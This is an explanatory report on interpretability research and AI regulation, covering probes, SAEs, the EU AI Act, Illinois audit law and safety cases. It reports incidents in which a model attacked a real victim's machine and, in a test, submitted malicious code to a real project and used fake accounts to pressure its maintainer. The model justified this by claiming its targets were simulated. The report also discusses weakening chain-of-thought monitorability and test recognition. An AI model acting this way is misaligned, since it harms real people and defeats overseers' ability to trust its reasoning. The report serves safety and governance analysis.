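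The model appears to have mistaken a real victim's machine for part of the exercise, but the evidence comes from its own words. It considered that the machine might belong to an outsider in only 1 per cent of its blocks of written reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it said in 79 per cent of answers that the machine was a target built for the exercise, and in the other 21 per cent that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. These later answers may be a fresh interpretation of the transcript rather than a report of what the model had represented at the time.

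A separate incident occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given its test models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

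By the end of August, Anthropic had identified two alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning (finding reasons for a conclusion one already wants to reach) and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI independently checked Mythos 5 by recreating the test in simulation. The model frequently argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

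So the model's written statement that its targets were simulated isn't reliable evidence that it represented them that way. The experiments leave at least two possibilities. The model might represent the harm during the attack and generate a justification for attacking anyway. Or it might encode the fact that the people are real but not use it until someone asks.

Internal evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. If the model represents real victims at the moment of the attack, that would favour the first explanation, whereas if it represents them only after the question, that would favour the second. Researchers could also remove the model's representation of a simulation. If the attack continued anyway, that would suggest that the model's argument had been an excuse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that such investigations often depend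 on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that his team at Anthropic has put considerable work into them.

Anthropic and AISI published their assessments on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at recognising tests. Better behaviour in another simulation wouldn't show which explanation is right, since both predict it. Suppressing the newer models' representations of being tested would allow a fairer comparison, with the same complications as in the Sonnet experiment.

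Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that the situation is simulated. This seems right, because otherwise such a claim could excuse harmful behaviour by any model. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the four earlier incidents.

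### When models write down less of their reasoning

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from chains of thought, which have always been an imperfect source. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put a hint to the answer in the prompt of a multiple-choice question. The models often used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

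In that case the chain of thought was incomplete. Newer models may be able to do without much of it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies were reporting on their own models, but the findings are unflattering to them, which makes the findings easier to believe.

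The newsletter Understanding AI quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the model's tests. The card reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and adds that Astra is significantly more able to control what its chain of thought contains. In an independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1.

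How much a model's success rate rises when its odds are 8.6 times better depends on the starting rate. If Fable 5.1 solved 10 per cent of a set of tasks without writing, its odds would be 1 to 9. Astra's odds would then be about 0.96 to 1, a success rate of 49 per cent. If Fable 5.1 solved 50 per cent, Astra would solve about 90 per cent.

Part of the reason may be a design change called recurrent depth. Unlike a standard transformer, Astra sends information from later layers back to earlier ones, so some layers process it more than once before the model produces the next token. A 100-layer model that runs through all its layers twice performs 200 steps in a row between tokens, and none of those steps produces readable text.

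OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied to critics that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would make the change so far moderate. The critics, who include three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, are more worried about later models that use more loops. The researchers believe their dismissals were connected to their warnings about monitorability, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

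These findings concern what Astra and Mythos 5.2 can do without writing, and none of them shows that either model hides harmful plans. But they weaken an assumption that many safety arguments rely on, that a model needs to write to do anything complicated. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought could therefore miss the planning entirely, and with Mythos 5 it might read a justification that doesn't reflect why the model acted.

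Monitoring a model's activations becomes more valuable as its text becomes less informative, because activations exist whether or not the model writes anything. The monitoring does not necessarily become more accurate, since researchers have usually relied on the chain of thought to label their training examples. Understanding AI points out that mechanistic interpretability has so far produced few practical techniques for supervising models.

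### Probes as monitors in deployment

The internal monitors already in use mostly look for things that are easier to detect than deception. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it had put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers had found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, so they designed new probes for long conversations.

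The same month, Anthropic described its own system, in which a probe on Claude's activations screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If checking a conversation with the classifier costs half as much as generating the answer, checking every conversation would add 50 per cent to the cost. If the probe costs almost nothing and flags 5 per cent of conversations, the classifier would add only 2.5 per cent. However, any harmful conversation the probe misses never reaches the classifier.

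Both accounts come from the companies themselves. They are good evidence that probing is a practical way to screen users' requests and uses little compute, but not that probes can check the model's own honesty.

SAE features can also serve as monitors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its researchers usually start with a transcript that shows worrying behaviour and look for important features in it, such as distress or evaluation awareness. They can then use these features as probes on other transcripts. The amount of output is one difficulty. If 100 latents are active per token, a 500-token turn produces 50,000 latent values, and many of the latents concern grammar or individual words.

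Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried to reduce the number of values a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces for each turn, to about 100, by averaging the activations over the whole turn before passing them to the SAE. They tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B with a conversation in which a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. An ordinary SAE showed mostly latents for digits and arithmetic, while the top latent of the averaged SAE was related to wrong answers in number puzzles.

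A Claude model then judged the two kinds of SAE. It picked the right turn out of ten 74 per cent of the time using the averaged features and 95 per cent of the time using the ordinary ones. But it preferred the averaged features as a complete description 77 per cent of the time. The averaged features seem better for an overview, while the ordinary ones keep details that an investigator may need. These results are preliminary and come from an open model, and a judge's preference doesn't show that the averaged features would catch more misbehaviour.

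### Why Google DeepMind turned away from SAEs

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In the first half of the year, it mainly tried to make the SAEs rebuild activations more accurately while staying interpretable. Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much from this, because the team couldn't tell from a better score whether the method was useful.

The team then compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. SAEs performed worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. SAEs did well when researchers didn't know what the model was doing and needed ideas. In March 2025, the team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

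Nanda's team went further in December 2025, adopting what he calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from a goal, such as making future models believe that they aren't being tested, and looks for a related task where it can measure success today. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should find an objective test of whether they have learned something true and useful. If they can't, they try something else.

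Nanda does not insist that every project use a model's internals. His team has, for example, read training transcripts from Gemini 3 to look for odd behaviour. He also wants interpretability researchers to investigate suspicious acts by models. If a model put a security hole into important monitoring code, it might be scheming or merely confused. He thinks people would respond properly only if they had a rigorous account of what happened and why. Anthropic's incident reports from the following year are attempts at such an account.

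The approach depends on choosing good tasks. A method that does best on today's models might fail on later ones that behave differently, and a test that takes weeks favours ideas that produce results quickly. Nanda accepts that the tasks only stand in for what he cares about, but argues that researchers can very easily fool themselves without such tests. His team's experience with SAEs in early 2024 supports this.

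### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent longer on the more ambitious programme of breaking models down into understandable parts and explaining how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

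Unlike Nanda, who emphasizes that the old methods lost to simpler ones, Lindsey stresses that the need has become urgent, because models have caused real incidents that someone has to explain and their written reasoning may soon be less reliable. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment instead of discovering it afterwards.

The team now focuses on monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research, at several levels of detail, on how models think and generalise. Anthropic hasn't dropped SAEs either, and in June its researchers still described them as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour.

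OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its models' internals. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026, but that their access falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Interpretability researchers from one assessor, Goodfire, will work inside OpenAI and analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert the developer would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

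## What do regulators need to know, and what can interpretability supply?

OpenAI's outside assessors work under contracts that the company negotiated, whereas a regulator starts from its legal duties. It needs to know what a system can do, whether the system will behave the same way with real users as it did with testers, and why an incident happened. It may also have to find out whether a developer has removed a hazard, or why a system refused somebody a loan. For each question, the table gives the best evidence that access to a model's internals can now provide.

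| Question | Best internal evidence now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| What can the system do? | Light fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that a model conceals | It reveals nothing about abilities that nobody thought to test |
| Will it behave outside tests as it did in them? | Repeating the tests while suppressing the model's representation of being tested | The edit may also suppress ordinary suspicion, or miss another representation of the test |
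| Why did an incident happen? | Readouts of the activations at the moment of the act, checked with edits | Readouts can contain false claims, and nobody knows how accurate they are about motives |
| Did the developer remove a hazard? | The probabilities of correct answers, and attempts to restore the knowledge | These can show that knowledge survived, but not that it has gone |
| Why did the system refuse this person? | Editing the feature for a suspected factor, such as nationality, to see whether the decision changes | Edits disturb other attributes, and the organisation that made the decision seldom has the weights |

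Fine-tuning and answer probabilities are in the table although neither involves reading activations, because both need more than a chat window.

Most of this evidence is better for identifying possible problems with a model than for showing that it is safe, but a regulator deciding whether to leave the model on the market would usually prefer evidence of safety.

### The gap between claims and access

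In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws have begun to assume more assurance of safety than anyone can give. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and similar texts, they estimate how much access to a model an evaluator would need to check the safety claims involved. They compare this with the access that independent evaluators routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, and call the shortfall the audit gap.

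The paper discusses seven texts in detail and gives its worst rating only to California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. The law concerns abilities that could cause a catastrophe, which the paper argues evaluators cannot verify without access to a model's internals. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing scheme, does best because many of its claims concern things ordinary tests can measure.

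Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, or to put limits on its bias. They object to using these tests to show that a model lacks something, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without that objective.

They are right about this, though internal evidence has the same problem, since an inactive feature doesn't prove that a model is honest. They also say interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself. But some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones, but most alarms from such a probe would be false if deception were rare. They also cite Anthropic's auditing game, where success seems to have depended on access to the training data.

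The legal texts also require less than the paper's title suggests. Under most of them, developers have to assess and manage risks, but nobody has to prove that a model has no hidden objective.

### Explaining outputs and decisions

The European Union's AI Act has two rules that people often connect with interpretability. One, *Article 13*, covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. It requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. They must also describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

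Article 13 requires that a deployer be able to interpret a system's output, but it does not require interpretability research or access to activations. A developer could comply with accurate error rates and a clear manual. Seth and Sankarapu point out that Article 14, on human oversight, calls for overseers to interpret outputs correctly but sets no standard for how faithful an explanation has to be. A developer might satisfy it with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that seem to have mattered most, even though such a map is poor evidence of why a language model gave its answer.

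According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the right covers decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

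Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. It could tell her that a system scored her application, that an employee relied on the score, and that two missed payments counted most against her. To check the last point, the bank can run the application again without the missed payments and see how the score changes. The bank doesn't need access to the model's internals for this test, and on this reading Article 86 doesn't require such access either. The bank shouldn't just ask the model for its reasons, because models often use information they don't mention.

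Internal evidence could help an applicant who suspects that the model inferred her nationality and refused her because of it. Someone would have to remove the nationality information from the model's activations and see whether the refusal became an approval. Finding that information with a probe wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show that the information affected the decision.

Changing the name on the application is an easier way to test whether the applicant's nationality influenced the decision. Editing the model's activations is useful mainly when her address, schooling and phrasing also reveal her nationality, because nobody can change all of those clues without changing the substance of the application. Even then, the bank probably rents the model and would need the developer to make the edit, although Article 86 makes the bank responsible for explaining the decision.

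### The Commission's power to look inside

The part of the AI Act closest to interpretability is its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chat assistants. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model to check the provider's compliance with the Act when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model.

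Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the right to request access as the most significant part of this power, and providers that refuse face fines. The AI Office has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, the date the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives for the start of enforcement.

Article 92 mentions source code and APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model, and otherwise refers only to "further appropriate technical means and tools". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, is much more specific. It lets the Commission request the model's weights, "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The article on access doesn't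 mention activations or interpretability, but reading the residual stream is one way to inspect a model's state, and steering is one way to modify it.

These rules came two months after Seth and Sankarapu's paper and make its rating of the EU partly out of date. Only the European Commission and the experts it appoints can use the new power to demand deeper access than the voluntary agreements usually provided. The AI Office doesn't have to use this power, and neither text requires it to examine a model's internals or requires the developer to understand them.

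The Commission must also state exactly which tools, components and conditions it wants, so its officials need to know in advance what would help. If it requested only activations, it would miss much of what worked in scored audits. Access to the weights would permit fine-tuning. The regulation does not list training data among its examples of access, though it may fall under the access that employees have.

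### What the Code of Practice offers evaluators

Developers of the most capable models have to assess systemic risks themselves, without waiting for the AI Office. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to doing this. Its signatories promise to give the people who evaluate their models "adequate access", including, as appropriate, access to activations, gradients, raw token scores, chains of thought, and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, enough computing power and enough time, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days.

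The same terms apply to independent external evaluators. A signatory must appoint these evaluators unless its model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

This is the clearest reference to a model's internals in any of these official texts, but "as appropriate" gives the developer considerable discretion. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to make the model misbehave, and model organisms, but not interpretability, so a developer could evaluate its model entirely by behaviour. Signatories also promise to give some external evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. The terms for this access mention chains of thought but not activations, which could become a serious omission as models write down less of their reasoning.

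Two other promises may indirectly involve interpretability. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. If the best available technique becomes suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, they may have to adopt it. They must also tell the AI Office what access their evaluators had, so the Office can see whether they could examine the model's internals.

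### American laws audit procedures

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first US law to require independent audits of the largest developers of advanced models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the law's size threshold, whichever is later.

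According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the yearly audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act and the internal controls meant to ensure it. Such an audit doesn't require interpretability, because the auditor can confirm that a company followed its published safety procedures without judging whether the model deceives anyone. If those procedures include monitoring activations with probes, the auditor would presumably check that the company ran the probes, but checking that they work would be a much larger job.

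The auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. No such standards exist yet for interpreting a model's features. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but a developer could argue that checking procedures doesn't require the weights. DLA Piper (2026) says that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The state might therefore not learn the details even if an auditor examined the model's internals.

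California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the other two state laws on advanced models, require transparency and safety reporting but no independent audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. That standard mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents rather than explain how their models work.

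Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should do the auditing. SB 813 proposed that the state authorise private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. Both dealt more with auditors' official status than with their methods. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act has raised the possibility of independent audits.

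The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA. The recommendation places no duty on developers.

### What a mechanistic audit would have to do

If a law required an audit of a model's internals, someone would have to define what a proper audit is. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes eight requirements that cover the whole process, from defining the safety property to checking that a correction worked.

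If a hospital used a model to sort patients' messages by urgency, doctors would first define the property that matters, such as not treating chest pain as less urgent because the patient is young. Technical auditors would then find the circuit, the connected parts of the model that produce the behaviour, and edit it to confirm that it has this effect. They would have to explain the circuit in terms that doctors understand and estimate how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. If the developer corrected a fault, the auditors would check that the correction lasted and caused no side effects.

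The paper finds that current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't automatically find the relevant circuits in large models, and they can't translate their findings into a specialist's concepts while stating reliably how much the translation covers.

For a regulator, explaining a circuit in words is probably a harder problem than finding it. With enough money, auditors can search by hand for the circuit behind one important behaviour. But if they tell a doctor that the model "considers age", and this describes only 30 per cent of what the circuit does, the doctor needs to know about the other 70 per cent. SAE labels don't come with a figure for how much they leave out, and a high label score doesn't provide one.

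The requirements that the paper doesn't list as failures are also hard to meet in practice. Light fine-tuning can undo unlearning, so a correction may not last, and edits to a single feature have changed answers on unrelated subjects. The paper also warns of explanations that seem right but aren't, and of models or developers that evade the audit.

Sengupta and colleagues (2025) propose basing private oversight on this kind of evidence. Developers would design models that auditors can inspect, with permanent logs that trace each decision to the circuits behind it. Certifiers would repeat standard editing tests on every new version of a model. Insurers would base prices partly on how robust the safety-critical circuits are, and buyers would require traceable decisions in their contracts.

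The proposal is attractive because it doesn't have to wait for a law. An insurer can refuse to cover a model that nobody has inspected. But the proposal assumes that auditors can find the same circuit again in the next version of a model, and even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents. Insurers would also need to know how often a given internal flaw leads to a loss, and nobody has those records. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the tools and trained staff don't exist at the necessary scale.

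Seth and Sankarapu, who wrote the 2025 proposal with Sengupta, now make a smaller suggestion, which is to add three kinds of internal evidence to the voluntary testing that developers already allow before release: probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching. Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones contribute to a behaviour. They also want laws to limit how much weight behavioural evidence is given. Their suggestion doesn't require tracing every decision, and researchers could score all three methods on models with planted flaws.

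### Who runs the tools, and on whose terms?

An evaluator can build interpretability tools or borrow the developer's. Probes take so little computing power that an evaluator can train them from scratch, on examples the developer hasn't seen. SAEs and natural language autoencoders take far more, and training one for a leading model could use up much of a 20-day evaluation. Borrowing saves that time, but the developer will have chosen the training data and labels. Evaluators could guard against this by first trying the borrowed tools on a copy of the model in which they have planted a flaw.

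Evaluators can access a model's weights without taking a copy away, either by working at the developer's offices or by sending their code to its servers. This reduces the risk of theft. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has published a report on secure third-party access that uses a matrix to compare access with risk.

Experts who work for the Commission must protect business secrets and follow security protocols. They also need to keep their methods from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to defeat a particular probe. The Commission can therefore require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Signatories of the Code similarly promise not to store or analyse external evaluators' test runs without permission.

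The Commission may have trouble finding experts who are both experienced and independent. Few people outside the AI companies have examined the internals of a leading commercial model, and some of them work under contract, as Goodfire does at OpenAI. When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude them, but they would have to declare their interests, and the provider could object to them.

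Goodfire's researchers are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with some of its employees' access. They may be able to follow a model through training and compare versions before and after a change. An official evaluation will more often begin after the model is on the market and somebody suspects a problem. But a company can decline to renew an embedded evaluator's contract, while a provider that refuses the Commission access risks a fine. The two arrangements could support each other, for instance if an embedded evaluator's published report gave the AI Office a reason to investigate.

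Any finding must also hold up if the provider challenges it. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider's outside technical experts can examine documents in the Commission's file under agreed terms. If the case relied on a steering experiment, these experts would surely ask whether random directions had the same effect, how many layers and strengths the evaluators had tried, and whether a second SAE contained the same latent.

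To answer, the evaluators would need records of their prompts, vectors and settings, including those from failed attempts. They would also need the exact version of the model, which a company may have replaced several times by then. The Code already expects evaluations to be reproducible, but an interpretability result has more settings to record than an ordinary test.

### One step in a safety case

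Internal evidence may be most useful to a regulator as part of a larger argument. In industries such as nuclear power, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. Similarly, under the European Commission's Code, signatories must justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

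Suppose a company wants to let a model write code on its own servers, and has to argue that the model won't sabotage its work. The argument might rest on these claims:

- The model committed no sabotage in 3,000 realistic tests.
- It doesn't behave better in tests than in real use.
- Other safeguards would catch most attempts before they did damage.

The test results support the claim about sabotage in tests, and the company can check its safeguards by staging attacks. Ordinary tests provide little support for the claim that the model behaves the same in real use, because a model that recognises tests could pass them all and still behave differently in real use. Evidence from inside the model can help assess that claim.

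The company computes a vector for the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeats the 3,000 tests while subtracting it. It also repeats them with random vectors of the same size. If sabotage appears only when the company subtracts the test-recognition vector, the argument fails. If no sabotage appears, the claim becomes more likely, and one can estimate by how much.

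Say the company's assessors start by putting the chance that the model hides a tendency to sabotage at 20 per cent. In trials on model organisms, the edit exposed such tendencies 60 per cent of the time, and it never produced sabotage in harmless models. A clean result then changes the probability to:

`(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.09`

The estimated chance falls from 20 to 9 per cent, which is useful but not enough to rely on alone. If the edit exposed only 10 per cent of hidden tendencies, the chance would fall to 18 per cent.

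The 60 per cent is the least reliable number here because it comes from planted flaws, and natural ones may be harder to expose. An assessor should therefore ask whether the other safeguards would be enough if the model behaved worse in real use. The company should also say when the evidence no longer applies. Further training can change how a model represents tests, so the company would have to compute a new vector and repeat the experiment for each new version.

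## How have interpretability findings been presented to policymakers and the public?

Lawmakers and voters more often learn about interpretability from letters, essays and news reports than from safety cases. A safety case can list every condition on which its evidence depends, but these other sources leave most of those conditions out. Some of their claims have closely matched the research, and at least one was false.

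### The "black box" that investors called solved

In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that researchers had solved the problem of opaque AI models, and it later repeated this to the UK Parliament. The firm wrote that supporters of safety guidelines often call models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which it said ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the claim.

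Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect models whose weights anyone can download. Its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, praises these models for freeing academics from commercial licences.

The firm did not name the advancements. That October, Bricken and colleagues published their SAE results on a model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Also in 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, these explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. Researchers had made a start on small models, and the firm presented this as a solution for all models. It also assumed that explaining a model would ensure its integrity, but even a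 complete explanation might show that the model is dangerous.

The phrase "black box" has two meanings, which makes this kind of mistake easier to make. A model can be a black box to an outside auditor because the developer won't share the weights, and publishing them solves that problem. It can also be a black box to a researcher who has the weights but can't tell why the model gives a particular answer, and publishing them doesn't help with that. The firm had written about the logic behind models' conclusions, so it was claiming to have an answer to the second problem.

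Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement along with Yann LeCun of Meta and the economist Tyler Cowen, said he hadn't proofread it and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has corrected the record with either government. Yudkowsky and Soares are not neutral, since they want to halt the development of advanced AI, but Casado and Carmack had themselves supported the claim they admitted was wrong.

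Parliament seems not to have relied on the claim that the black box problem had been solved. In May 2024, another parliamentary committee described the problem as perhaps the most far-reaching challenge in governing AI, according to WiredGov. The committee concluded that if nobody can see a model's chain of reasoning, there must be stronger testing of its outputs.

### An MRI for AI

Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Nanda answered a month later, was about tools that didn't exist yet. Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a critical article published by AI Frontiers in May 2025. That means between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to say whether he was right. A policymaker who remembers the MRI comparison but forgets the dates could easily think that developers already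 have such a scanner.

A scan of a model's internals would be useful because a model that recognises a test can give its testers the answers they want, and the scan wouldn't depend on those answers. Some results published since then are modest steps towards such a scan. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, and a natural language autoencoder helped an AI agent find a hidden aim without any training data.

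The AI Frontiers article expresses doubt that research on neurons and circuits will lead to a scanner. It argues that language models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. The article argues that if such a short explanation were possible, the model itself could have been far simpler. Summaries also tend to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

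The argument about size is mainly an argument against a complete explanation. A scan is easier because it could detect only one property, much as a doctor can find a fracture without explaining the whole skeleton. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, especially since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs tend to miss rare features.

The article also reviews a decade of disappointments:

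- Saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values.
- One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts.
- Google DeepMind needed months to find the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
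- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

The author overstates the case in concluding from this record that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". According to Nanda, the simpler methods that beat SAEs at Google DeepMind were probes and steering vectors, and both also work on a model's activations. Their success is therefore weak evidence that reading a model's internals is useless.

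The author recommends methods of this kind, called representation engineering, which look for patterns across many neurons instead of taking the model apart. The article credits them with making models more honest and harder to attack, but the author helped develop them and doesn't examine their record as critically. For example, contrast vectors did far worse than a plain instruction in AxBench, and Tan and colleagues found that they often backfire.

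The two sides are closer than the article's title suggests. Its author agrees that an MRI for AI would be useful, and points out that a real MRI scan detects blood flow and can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. They disagree about whether to start from neurons or from larger patterns. The author doesn't believe that looking inside models is pointless, though someone who reads only the title could conclude that it is.

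### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* against the view that single neurons are hard to read, which critics and supporters of mechanistic interpretability had mostly shared in 2025. Cammarata had earlier helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous as an example of a neuron with unrelated meanings.

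He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Cats have pointed faces, and cars look roughly pointed from the front. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for foxes and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann and the snail make the new description more convincing, because a description should also predict when a neuron stays inactive.

In what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, a neuron learns one pattern during training and then adds related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

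Researchers can study a neuron directly if the concepts in it are related. In superposition, a network puts unrelated concepts together only because they seldom occur at the same time, so researchers need a second model, such as an SAE, to separate them.

Cammarata's clearest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. He and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is good evidence that the old architecture, rather than a shortage of neurons, made the layer hard to interpret. But the improved version is a different network, and results from an image model may not apply to language models.

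TheZvi describes his essay *I Can See Everything* as a working hypothesis. He labels as "highly speculative" the idea that studying neurons directly might be most of what researchers need.

### Three percentages

Three figures made the essay sound like a sudden breakthrough.

| Share of units that passed | Model | Units | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's explanation captured more than half of the variation in activity |
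| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The test in the first row is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because 5,203 is 1.7 per cent of 307,200.

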